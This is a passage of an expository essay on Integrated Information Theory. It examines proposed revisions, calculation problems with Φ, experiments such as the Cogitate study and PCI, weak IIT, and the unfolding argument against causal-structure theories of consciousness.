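IIT leaves the environment out because of its intrinsicality postulate, under which only interactions among a complex's own units count. The environment still shapes experience indirectly. According to *Shannon information and integrated information* (2024), inputs that occur together while an animal is awake strengthen the connections between its neurons, and sleep weakens connections. Over many cycles, the connections that survive tend to suit the environment. This influence can enter the calculation because it has changed the connections between units.

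A condition on the link to the environment would therefore seem to contradict the intrinsicality postulate. But exclusion already makes a system's consciousness depend on facts outside it, because a set of units can't be conscious by itself if a larger set containing it has a higher φs. Mørch has argued that this makes exclusion inconsistent with intrinsicality. Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated information theory: the good, the bad and the misunderstood*, reply that intrinsicality requires only that consciousness not depend on an external observer's point of view. On this reading, matter outside the system can affect whether it is conscious.

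The reply rescues exclusion, but it also supports adding a condition about the world. Whether a brain's wiring reflects its surroundings is a physical fact that doesn't depend on an observer. If the condition is a yes/no filter, it also resembles exclusion in affecting whether there is an experience while leaving its content to the cause–effect structure. A supporter of IIT who wanted to reject such a condition would need the stricter reading. *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory*, by Marshall, Findlay and colleagues, provides that reading when it describes an experience as existing for its subject "without reference to any external observer or entity". That wording rules out a condition about the world, but it also revives Mørch's objection.

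Dependence on an observer is a more serious problem, because it violates both the lenient and the strict readings of intrinsicality. If a theorist could freely choose the period or the grain, the same system could be conscious under one choice and unconscious under another. A definition based on evolutionary history avoids this problem, since a brain's ancestry doesn't depend on the observer, but it satisfies only the lenient reading.

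### Self-models defined from the inside

A self-model wholly inside the system does not depend on the environment. To find out whether it also does not depend on an observer, one needs a way to identify a system's states without labelling them from outside. In *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, Kanai and Ma (2026) propose treating two states as the same only if the system would respond identically from either of them to every intervention on its parts, whichever internal parts one then read out.

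The example has two units, x and y, and an external input. At each step x copies y, and y becomes the XOR of x and the input. The system's output is x. For a limited time, a feed-forward circuit with a new pair of units for each step could produce the same outputs, as could a stored table that lists the right output for every series of inputs. The three systems differ when one intervenes on them. Keeping y switched off takes a change to one unit in the original system but to a whole series of units in the feed-forward circuit, and the table need not contain anything that plays the role of y.

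One could look for a self-model in the same way, by altering part of the system and seeing how its confidence, memory and actions change. But the method still depends on some choices by theorists. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026), a related paper, describes its account as conditionally independent of observers. Once someone has chosen the system's boundary, its interface and the permitted interventions, the system's own dynamics determine how its states group together. Kanai and Ma also leave open how to choose the grain and which groupings matter for consciousness.

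IIT could fill part of this gap, because it already uses φs to select a system's border and grain. But it has no rule for deciding which states are models, or whether a gate that only copies another gate counts as a model. An internal self-model is compatible with intrinsicality on either reading, but the revised theory would be universal only if it defined self-models in terms of causes and effects.

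### Ties in the calculation

How much exactness a revision would lose depends on how exact IIT was before it. Version 3.0 was inexact even for some systems of two gates. One such system has an AND gate, which switches on only if all its inputs are on, and an OR gate, which switches on if any input is on. Both gates are off, and each takes the present states of both as its inputs.

Version 3.0 assigned each subset of units the single past cause with the highest integrated information. For the AND gate, three candidates tie at 1/6: its own past state, the OR gate's past state and the two together. Other subsets also have ties. The different ways of breaking these ties give the intact pair 81 possible cause–effect structures and each cut version nine. Version 3.0 defined Φ as the distance between the intact structure and the cut one, so Φ varies with these choices. The pair has 83 different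 values of Φ, including zero, so the same rules classify the pair as both conscious and unconscious.

Krohn and Ostwald had already pointed out in *Computing Integrated Information* (2016) that ties leave Φ undetermined, and with it the experience the structure is supposed to describe. One remedy is to choose the largest of the tied causes, which would settle the AND gate's cause in this example. Another is to choose the smallest, which would not settle it, because the two single gates are equally small. Neither remedy works in general, because tied causes can be the same size.

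Version 4.0 reduces the loss of exactness because it identifies complexes by φs alone, as in the worked examples in *System Integrated Information* (2022). For the AND–OR pair, the 4.0 formula gives a single answer, a φs of zero. The AND gate takes its own state as an input, and that state is off, so the gate will stay off whatever the OR gate sends. Cutting the connection from OR to AND therefore loses nothing.

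Ties can still affect how conscious a complex is. A gate that treats two inputs alike may have two equally good causes under the IIT 4.0 formulas. The gate's own integrated information is the same whichever cause is chosen, but relations depend on which units the causes and effects cover. Φ could therefore depend on the choice unless a further rule breaks the tie.

### Physical systems and idealised ones

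Real physical systems raise problems beyond ties. Barrett and Mediano (2019), in *The Phi measure of integrated information is not well-defined*, identified three in version 3.0. Its formula used a distance between states, and there is no uniquely correct distance when units have more than two states. It gave all states equal probability, which is impossible if a quantity such as a neuron's voltage has no exact upper or lower limit. It also assumed that a system's next state depends only on its present one, but in many processes earlier states matter too.

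Their example of memory is a number that goes up or down by one at random at each step. An observer records only whether it is above some threshold. Calculating Φ from this record requires the chance that a number now above the threshold will still be above it at the next step. That chance depends on how far above the threshold the number is, which the record doesn't show. If ten positions above the threshold are equally likely, the chance of dropping to the threshold or below is 1 in 20. With a hundred positions, it is 1 in 200. The number can rise without limit, and IIT provides no basis for choosing how many positions to count.

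The 4.0 formulas avoid the first problem because they no longer use a distance between states. Barrett and colleagues argue that the other two remain. Under IIT, researchers must consider every possible grain and use the one with the highest integrated information, so a single grain without a value leaves the maximum undefined. Brain activity has memory at the grains researchers typically use, so Barrett and colleagues conclude that the calculation has no result for a brain. They add that nobody has done the calculation for a realistic model of any physical system. They suggest rebuilding the formula to use only the system's present state, though this would make causes and effects less central to the theory.

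If they are right, IIT is exact about idealised networks of gates that update in steps, but not yet about brains. Trivial systems are easy to describe this way, so a revised theory would most clearly give up a definite verdict on systems like grids, where almost nobody outside IIT trusts the verdict. The loss of exactness is therefore smaller than it first appears. It still matters to anyone who hopes mathematicians will repair Φ, because even a perfect repair would not define representation.

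### What the calculation takes

A value can be well defined even if nobody can compute it. Ten units form 1,023 sets that might be the complex, and the full set can be divided into parts in about 116,000 ways, not counting the direction of each cut. For 20 units, the numbers rise to about a million sets and 52 trillion divisions. Barrett and Mediano note that the time needed to compute Φ grows faster than exponentially with the number of units, even at a fixed grain.

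They treat this as separate from the three problems above. A physical system might have a definite maximum even if no one could search all the possibilities. Vagueness about representation is different, because more computing power would not determine what counts as a model.

Marshall and colleagues propose to estimate φs by examining only the most promising states and cuts, or by sampling states and cuts at random and reporting a margin of error. They would first check the estimates on networks small enough for an exact calculation. Earlier shortcuts lacked a systematic account of their errors. Any progress here would also help a revised theory, but the added condition would need its own estimates.

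### Digital computers and the limits of a filter

A yes/no filter applied after exclusion can only remove systems from IIT's list of conscious ones. A filter applied before exclusion can add systems to the list, but it cannot add a set of units whose φs is zero.

This matters for conventional digital computers, which IIT's supporters already judge not to be conscious, whatever they compute. Marshall and colleagues test this judgment on a system of four units and a simple 117-unit computer that simulates it. The computer stores the four units' states and their table of transition probabilities. It takes eight updates to compute each step of the original system, and it reproduces the same sequence of states. The four units form one complex with many distinctions and relations. The computer as a whole has a φs of zero and breaks up into 24 small complexes, none with a Φ above 6.

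The researchers then rewired the four-unit system and reprogrammed the computer to match. The system's cause–effect structure changed considerably, while the computer's stayed much the same. Grouping the computer's parts into larger units didn't reproduce the four-unit system's structure either. According to Marshall and colleagues, a larger computer of the same design could simulate any system and would still break up in this way.

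Adding a condition would not change this verdict on whole computers, even if the program contained a detailed model of the world and itself. People who find representation a plausible condition because it captures what minds do may not welcome this result. Kanai and Ma, for instance, argue that if consciousness depends on a system's causal and computational organisation, a simulation that physically realises that organisation would be conscious too. A revised IIT would have to explain why consciousness requires a system to represent the world and itself, even though what the system computes can never make it conscious.

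A filter could remove the 24 small complexes, which count as very slightly conscious if one applies IIT strictly. It could also change which machines with other designs count as conscious. Marshall and colleagues limit their conclusion to the standard architecture, in which signals pass through central bottlenecks. They leave open whether neuromorphic computers, whose circuits imitate the brain's parallel wiring, could form a large complex. If one did, IIT would count it as conscious, but under a revised theory that would also depend on what it represents.

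### The proposals compared

Barrett and colleagues offer another response to the grid, one that uses no filter. They would measure how conscious a system is in several ways instead of by Φ alone: its average Φ over time, how much its experience changes, and how complex its cause–effect structure is. A large idle grid would have a high average Φ, no change and very little complexity, so they conclude that its experience would be minimal however large it was. This keeps IIT's implication that the grid is conscious but drops the claim that it is more conscious than a person. The drawback is that two systems may no longer have a definite order, since one can score higher on Φ and the other on complexity. Barrett and colleagues also don't specify how to measure complexity.

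They see a place for weak IIT as well. It has no verdict on grids to defend, but it also gives up universality altogether.

The table lists the systems that each proposal would exclude beyond those IIT already rules out. If a proposal is a separate theory, its entry describes the result of combining its condition with IIT.

| Proposal | Further systems it excludes | What it leaves undefined | Parts of IIT it keeps |
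|---|---|---|---|
| Version 4.0, unchanged | none | φs and Φ for systems with memory or unbounded continuous states | all |
| Barrett and colleagues' several measures | none, but a grid's experience counts as minimal | how to measure complexity | all except Φ as the sole measure of amount |
| Chalmers's availability axiom | grids, if they do not use their information in the right way | what counts as use | the route from axioms; the rest depends on the postulate |
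| Chang and colleagues' information closure, as a filter | isolated grids | which environment counts, and how much surprise a conscious system can undergo | φs and exclusion |
| Safron's world model | isolated grids and idle ones | how to measure coherence in space, time and cause | integration, though he would also allow it in software |
| McQueen's illusionist version | grids and copying pairs, if it requires introspection | what introspection is | the postulates and the calculation, but not felt experience |
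| Graziano's i-IIT | anything without a model of its own integration | what counts as such a model, and how neurons could detect integration | integrated information, as the thing the brain models |
| Tallam's synergy condition | systems whose parts carry no synergistic information about their next state; some pairs of XOR gates pass | what would make that information a self-model | φs and exclusion |
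| General reasoning, as a filter | grids, chains and thermostats | the standard of reasoning, and whether the reasoning system must lie inside the complex | φs and exclusion |
| Weak IIT | no verdict on grids | which systems outside the experiments are conscious | measures of integration, as correlates |

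## What experiments can show about a revised theory

Weak IIT treats integrated information only as a correlate of consciousness, so its claims are limited to what experiments on people can support. A version of IIT with an added condition claims more, and few experiments could distinguish it from the original. A healthy, awake person's brain is highly integrated and also represents the world and, to some degree, itself, so both theories imply that the person is conscious. Both also imply that a brain area that represents things without being integrated has no experience.

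IIT and the revised theory disagree only about a brain that is integrated but fails the added condition. IIT predicts that such a brain has an experience, and the revised theory predicts that it has none. To find out which is right, researchers need people who enter such a state and can describe it afterwards. If someone describes an experience, the condition is wrong. If they describe nothing, they may have had no experience or may have forgotten it. These cases can therefore refute a condition more easily than confirm it. Dreams already refute the requirement of a working link to the surroundings, and awareness without content may refute the requirement of some kinds of self-representation.

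To confirm an added condition such as self-monitoring, a supporter would need something like a drug that disabled self-monitoring but left integration unchanged. People who took it would have to report consistently that they had experienced nothing, and researchers would have to show that the drug had not merely blocked their memory of an experience.

### The Cogitate study

*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known test of IIT, which instead compared its predictions with those of the neuronal version of global workspace theory. In that theory, the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, helps to broadcast information widely. Supporters of both theories agreed beforehand on the predictions and on what would count as failure. Researchers with no stake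 in either theory formed the Cogitate Consortium, which collected and analysed the data.

All 256 participants did the same task. In one group, 120 lay in a functional MRI scanner. Another 102 had the magnetic fields of their brains recorded (magnetoencephalography, or MEG), and the other 34 were epilepsy patients with electrodes inside their skulls. Participants saw clear images of faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes, one at a time. Each image faced left, right or forward and stayed on screen for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. Participants watched for two target images in each block, which let the researchers compare images that mattered to the task with images that did not.

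| Question | IIT | Workspace theory |
|---|---|---|
| Where does the brain hold what a person sees? | Mainly at the back, with nothing added by the front: passed | In the prefrontal cortex too: found for category, but not for identity and hardly at all for orientation |
| What happens while the image stays in view? | Activity at the back lasts as long as the image: passed, although information about orientation faded | The prefrontal cortex responds when the image appears and again when it vanishes: the second response was missing |
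| Which areas synchronise? | Early visual areas and areas selective for faces or objects, throughout: failed | Those selective areas and the prefrontal cortex, briefly: failed on the planned measure, found with an exploratory one |

A computer could use data from the implanted electrodes to tell faces from objects, with over 95% accuracy from the back of the cortex and about 70% from the front. Accuracy for the direction a face was pointing was about 95% at the back. At the front, only MEG gave above-chance accuracy for direction (35%, compared with 33% for guessing), and that signal may have leaked from elsewhere. Adding the prefrontal data to the data from the back never improved the decoding.

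IIT's success on duration rests on few recording sites. Of 657 electrodes at the back of the brain, 25 tracked how long the image lasted, and only eight of the 53 face-selective electrodes did. But none of the 655 prefrontal electrodes showed the pair of responses that workspace theory predicted. The most direct challenge to IIT was its failure on synchrony. IIT predicted lasting synchrony in the gamma range, but the recordings showed only brief synchrony at low frequencies. The theory's proponents blame this result on sparse sampling, and they have a point, since only 12 electrodes lay in the early visual areas, against 472 in the prefrontal cortex. Ferrante and colleagues grant the limitation but say their study still offered the best conditions so far for testing the prediction.

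None of these results directly tests an added condition, because every participant was awake and looking at something. IIT's proponents go further than the data when they take the results to support their claim that the back of the cortex is sufficient for consciousness. The front of each participant's brain was working throughout, and decoding shows that an area carries information, not that it could support an experience alone.

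The prefrontal results narrow the options for a self-representation condition. Ferrante and colleagues explain that these results challenge higher-order theories in which the prefrontal cortex supplies the content of what a person sees, but not those in which it only makes content held elsewhere conscious. A supporter of the condition could therefore still require a monitor that registers that the person is seeing something, as long as the monitor doesn't have to represent the details.

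Ferrante and colleagues acknowledge that the mathematical core of either theory is difficult to test directly. They tested claims about which parts of the brain matter, which a theorist can revise while keeping the core. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* concludes that the study revealed more about the limits of the measurements than about the theories, partly because rival theories make the same predictions about brain areas. IIT and a revised IIT would make identical predictions about brain areas unless the added condition changed the location of the complex.

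### Interfering with the prefrontal cortex

A follow-up experiment is more relevant because it will disrupt one part of the brain and examine the effects on the rest. In *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026) plan to show images and play sounds to macaques and mice while recording from individual neurons. On some trials, they will disrupt the prefrontal cortex, using electrical stimulation in the macaques and light that silences neurons in the mice. If self-monitoring depends on the prefrontal cortex, this would briefly damage the animals' self-model while leaving the back of the cortex integrated.

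The outcome may still not decide between the theories. IIT passes this part of the test if researchers can decode the stimulus from the back of the cortex with better than chance accuracy during the disruption. Workspace theory passes if the disruption changes decoding in the parietal cortex of macaques and lowers it in mice. A drop in accuracy from 90% to 70%, where guessing gives 50%, would meet both criteria.

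Decoding is also disputable evidence of experience. If the prefrontal cortex were disrupted and the image remained decodable, a supporter of the self-model condition could say that the animal was processing the image unconsciously, as a sleeping brain processes sounds. Gibbons and colleagues assume that their animals consciously perceive the stimuli, which is reasonable for an alert monkey looking at a large picture. But IIT and a revised theory would disagree about whether the animal still consciously perceives them during the disruption.

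### Silent neurons and silenced neurons

Unlike most other theories, IIT predicts that a neuron that could fire but is not firing still contributes to experience, because Φ does not require activity. Disabling that neuron should therefore change the experience, even though the neuron was inactive both before and after.

*Testing the role of spontaneous activity in visuospatial perception with patterned optogenetics* (Takahashi, Pontes Quero and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment on this prediction. The experiment is part of INTREPID, a collaboration led by the University of Amsterdam that compares IIT with two theories based on predictive processing, the idea that the brain perceives by predicting its sensory input. According to neurorepresentationalism, background firing matters to experience only if it is strong enough to affect other neurons. Active inference emphasises how an animal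 chooses actions to reduce its uncertainty.

A mouse with its head held still sees two small striped patches for 200 milliseconds, one on each side. It licks a spout on the left or right to show which side the midpoint between the patches is on, so it has to compare their positions. On some trials, the researchers shine light only on the regions of the left primary visual cortex that are not responding to a patch. The light activates a protein that stops the neurons there from firing, while the regions that respond to the patches keep working.

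Takahashi and colleagues vary how active the unresponsive neurons are by changing the background on the screen. In pilot recordings, a grey background left their firing rate statistically indistinguishable from zero. A black background produced a little firing, too weak to affect a downstream area, and static noise produced enough to affect it.

IIT predicts that the mouse will lose its sense of where things are on the affected side in all three cases, somewhat like a stroke patient who neglects half of the visual field. Neurorepresentationalism predicts this loss only with the noisy background. Active inference predicts no such neglect, though the mouse's speed or accuracy might change. The researchers expect about 70% correct responses normally and will conclude that neglect has occurred only if the rate falls below 30%. Data collection was at an early stage when the protocol appeared in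 February 2025.

A philosophical objection is that no response from the animal could count as evidence, because neurons that cannot fire also cannot help produce a lick. If the mouse answers wrongly, its experience of space may have collapsed, or its experience may be unchanged while the circuit that guides the answer has lost some of its parts. The grey background helps with this objection, but only if the silenced neurons would have stayed silent anyway until the mouse had decided. IIT's more extreme prediction, that a person could be conscious while no neuron in the brain was firing, is even harder to test, since that person could not report anything.

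The mouse experiment could not distinguish IIT from a revised theory that keeps the identity between experiences and cause–effect structures, because both would predict the same loss. But if inactivating neurons that are already silent changes nothing, one of the reasons for thinking that an idle grid is conscious disappears, and no added condition would be needed to exclude it. A grid whose gates were switching on and off would remain a problem. If the mice show neglect, it will be easier to believe that inactive parts can contribute to an experience, though it will not follow that they could make up a whole experience without an active brain around them.

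### How complex is the echo?

The most practical tool to come out of research on IIT is the perturbational complexity index (PCI), which Casali, Gosseries and colleagues introduced in 2013. A magnetic pulse through the scalp stimulates a patch of cortex, and EEG electrodes record the brain's response. Researchers turn the response into a table of ones and zeros showing which parts of the cortex were significantly active at each moment, and a compression algorithm counts the distinct patterns in the table. In outline,

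PCI = c × log₂ L / (L × H),

where L is the number of entries in the table, c is the number of distinct patterns, and H adjusts for how evenly the entries divide into ones and zeros. If the response stays near the stimulated patch or spreads everywhere in the same form, the table compresses well and the score is low. A high score requires a response that spreads widely and differs from place to place, which is roughly what one would expect from a system that is both integrated and rich in information.

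In *Stratification of unresponsive patients by an independently validated index of brain complexity*, Casarotto, Comanducci and colleagues (2016) calibrated PCI on 150 people whose state they could establish from reports. Some were awake, some were dreaming or under ketamine and described experiences afterwards, and others were in dreamless sleep or under anaesthetics that left them with nothing to report. A cutoff of 0.31 separated the conscious states from the unconscious ones perfectly, but the researchers chose it using the same data, so this result slightly overstates its accuracy. They then tested the cutoff on patients with brain injuries. Of 38 patients in a minimally conscious state, who show slight but definite signs of awareness, 36 scored above it. So did nine of 43 patients who showed no such signs.

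These results are good evidence that integration of some kind accompanies consciousness in human brains. The dreamers and the people under ketamine scored high even though they were unresponsive, so PCI tracks something other than wakefulness or the ability to react. Tononi and Boly say that IIT's postulates account for the loss of consciousness in dreamless sleep and its return in dreams, and they count practical methods for assessing unresponsive patients among the theory's achievements.

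The evidence does little to show whether integration is sufficient for consciousness, because every brain in the calibration had grown in a body, learned about a world, and at some time been able to report on itself. Deep sleep simplifies the echo, but it also disrupts attention, memory and any model the brain has of its own states, so the revised theory predicts the same scores as the original. The agreement between the score and the reports comes from people who either meet all the various added conditions or fail several of them at once.

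PCI also differs from Φ because computing it doesn't involve searching for the complex, putting the units into every possible state, or identifying distinctions and relations. Someone could apply the same procedure to a grid by flipping one XOR gate and recording how the disturbance spread. The score might be high or low, depending on how well the pattern compressed. Either way, there would be nothing to calibrate the cutoff against, because no grid has ever reported an experience. The nine unresponsive patients present a milder version of this problem, since their brains at least resemble those of the people in the calibration.

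### Weak IIT

In *The strength of weak integrated information theory* (2022), Mediano, Rosas, Bor, Seth and Barrett proposed building only on this kind of evidence. They call the usual theory strong IIT, because it identifies consciousness with properties of a maximum of integrated information. In weak IIT, researchers instead test practical hypotheses about how aspects of consciousness relate to measures of information in the brain. They argue that weak IIT can explain the existing findings, including those with PCI, without the rest of the theory.

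Weak IIT isn't tied to a set of axioms or a single formula, so researchers can replace a measure that behaves badly. One example is the simple subtraction that McQueen used for his two copying gates. Suppose two units never interact, but both flip at every step and always share the same state, with on and off equally likely. The pair carries one bit about its own next state, and each unit carries one bit about its own. The subtraction gives 1 − (1 + 1) = −1 because it counts the same bit twice. Several of the same researchers later developed integrated information decomposition, which separates information that the parts share from information that exists only in their combination. Adding the shared bit back gives zero, as it should for two units that don't affect each other.

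Luppi, Mediano and colleagues (2024) applied this method to brain scans in *A synergistic workspace for human consciousness revealed by integrated information decomposition*. They found less integrated information in certain brain regions during anaesthesia and in patients with disorders of consciousness, and it recovered when people woke from the anaesthetic. They interpret these regions as part of a workspace, an idea from IIT's main rival that a supporter of strong IIT could not easily adopt.

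The grid is no problem for weak IIT, which can hold that high Φ has no bearing on whether a grid is conscious. Similarly, a high temperature is a useful sign of illness in people but not in ovens. An obvious objection is that this abandons what made IIT a theory of consciousness. Tononi set out to explain what an experience is and why it feels as it does, and a list of correlates explains neither. McQueen argues more generally that even if integrated information is present whenever consciousness is, that correlation itself needs explaining.

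The reply is correct as an objection to stopping at weak IIT, but researchers could still start there. Some are content to stop. *Are grand theories of consciousness a load of cobblers?* (Highfield, 2026) reports that Melvyn Goodale and Adrian Owen, two senior figures in the field, doubt that such theories have proved useful. Someone who wants a revised theory could instead use weak IIT to test whether an added condition is justified. Researchers would measure integration and, say, self-monitoring in the same people across many states, and ask whether self-monitoring helps to predict reports of experience once they know the level of integration. If it never does, the case for adding it is poor. If it does, they have a better predictor for human beings and a reason to look for a theory that explains why.

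### Whether Φ measures consciousness at all

All these proposals assume that Φ is at least part of what makes a system conscious. Merker, Williford and Rudrauf (2021) argue in *The integrated information theory of consciousness* that Φ instead measures how effectively a network with specialised parts passes information around the whole. A conscious brain may need this ability, but they see no reason to identify it with experience. They say that doing so commits IIT to attributing consciousness to large electrical power grids, networks of genes that regulate one another, social networks and some circuit boards.

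A supporter of IIT would dispute parts of this list. The exclusion postulate rules out a social network if its members have a higher φs than the network does. It gives less reason to rule out the power grid, whose components are not conscious people.

The human evidence does not settle the matter, because a brain that passes information around effectively would also respond to a magnetic pulse with a complex echo. If Merker and colleagues are right, an added condition could still improve IIT's verdicts, but those verdicts would then depend mostly on the condition rather than on Φ. Doerig and colleagues warned that such repairs might have this result. Φ would then have to explain differences among systems that all met the condition. Experiments on people could look for such differences, at least with measures that stand in for Φ.

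### Two tollbooths

In experiments on consciousness, researchers learn what a person experiences from behaviour, such as speech or button presses. Doerig, Schurger, Hess and Herzog base an objection to IIT on this in *The unfolding argument* (2019). For any network with feedback, one can construct a feed-forward network that gives the same outputs for the same inputs, by replacing the loops with a longer chain of units. The original may have a high Φ, while the feed-forward version has a Φ of zero. The two would still give the same reports and pass the same behavioural tests. Doerig and colleagues conclude that a theory that ties consciousness to causal structure is either false or outside the scope of science.

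In *Falsification and consciousness*, Kleiner and Hoel (2021) generalised the argument. They distinguish a theory's prediction about a system's experience, usually based on the system's internal workings, from an experimenter's inference about that experience, usually based on the system's reports. If someone can change the workings without changing the reports, the prediction changes but the inference does not, so the theory must be wrong about at least one of the two versions of the system. A theory can avoid this problem by making the prediction and the inference depend on the same facts, but then the two could never disagree, and no experiment could show that the theory was false.

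In *Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies*, Hanson and Walker (2020) built a tabletop example of a tollbooth that lifts its barrier after eight coins. Its circuit has to step through eight internal states and return to the start. Three binary components are enough to label these states, and Hanson and Walker label them in two ways.

| Coins received | Circuit with feedback | Feed-forward circuit |
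|---|---|---|
| 0 | 000 | 000 |
| 1 | 110 | 100 |
| 2 | 010 | 010 |
| 3 | 101 | 110 |
| 4 | 111 | 001 |
| 5 | 011 | 101 |
| 6 | 001 | 011 |
| 7 | 100 | 111 |

The labels in the middle column are randomly chosen. To produce them, each component must depend on the others, and the circuit's Φ is above zero in every state. The labels on the right follow a pattern. The leftmost component flips with every coin, the middle one flips only when the leftmost is 1, and the last flips only when both of the others are 1. Each component therefore depends only on itself and those to its left, so the circuit's Φ is zero.

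Defenders of IIT had pointed out that unfolding a network usually makes it much larger, so the two systems differ in efficiency. Hanson and Walker remove that difference by comparing two circuits that each have three components and eight states, with the states corresponding one to one. If an experimenter infers consciousness from what the tollbooth does, IIT is already false, because it makes different predictions about machines that do the same thing. If the experimenter infers it from the labels, the only evidence for a difference in experience is the difference in Φ that the theory was supposed to explain. Hanson and Walker suggest a measure of how complex the computation is, regardless of how it is built, which gives both circuits the same value. They concede that this measure seems much too simple to capture experience.

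Tononi and Boly accept that a system can behave like a conscious one without having experience, as IIT implies for digital computers. A defender can add that no real experiment replaces a brain with an unfolded version, a feedforward network with the same input-output behaviour. Researchers compare different states of a brain whose wiring stays much the same, and they trust a person's reports because that person is built like them. They need not trust the same words from a machine that is built differently.

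This seems a fair answer to the charge that no evidence could count against IIT, and the failed prediction about synchrony suggests that evidence can count against at least its account of the brain. But if we can trust reports only from systems built like people, then no report could correct what IIT, or a revised theory, implies about tollbooths and grids.

### Adding a condition defined by behaviour

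A condition defined by function, such as being able to report one's own states, could bring IIT back into line with behaviour, depending on how the condition combines with Φ. Albantakis and colleagues' three counting circuits are a convenient test because they do the same job with different values of Φ. Since the circuits behave alike, any condition defined by behaviour gives them all the same score, C. The table uses an illustrative value of 2 for C, and the filter passes any system with a C of at least 1.

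| Φ | C | Filter | Product | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21.01 | 2 | 21.01 | 42.02 | 2 |
| 3.64 | 2 | 3.64 | 7.28 | 2 |
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The filter does not change the disagreement, and multiplying by C changes only its scale. Taking the smaller figure reduces the disagreement, because the two integrated circuits now get the same result. But the third circuit still counts as unconscious, although it behaves just like the others. Unfolding produces circuits of that kind, so the main problem remains under every rule.

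If the condition is the ability to report, all three circuits and both tollbooths fail it, so the revised theory would call them all unconscious. This answers Hanson and Walker's example but not their argument, because someone could unfold a system that does report its states. The unfolded twin would give the same reports and meet the same condition, but its Φ would still be zero. A behavioural condition therefore removes the conflict only for systems that give no reason to infer consciousness. Removing it for every system would require behaviour alone to determine whether a system is conscious, and the theory would then no longer need Φ.

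Kleiner and Hoel's result gives another reason not to make self-report a condition for consciousness. If a theory says that only systems able to report are conscious, and experimenters use reports to find out which systems are conscious, a system that can't report could never prove the theory wrong. The rest of the theory could still be tested this way, but a supporter would have to test the new clause with other signs of experience, such as an infant's reaction to pain, and accept that they might count against it.

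Defining the condition by internal structure avoids that circularity. The unfolded twin might then lack a self-model as well as integration, even if it talked about itself as fluently as the original. There would then be two reasons to call the twin unconscious under the revised theory, compared with one under IIT, and the twin's behaviour would not reveal either.
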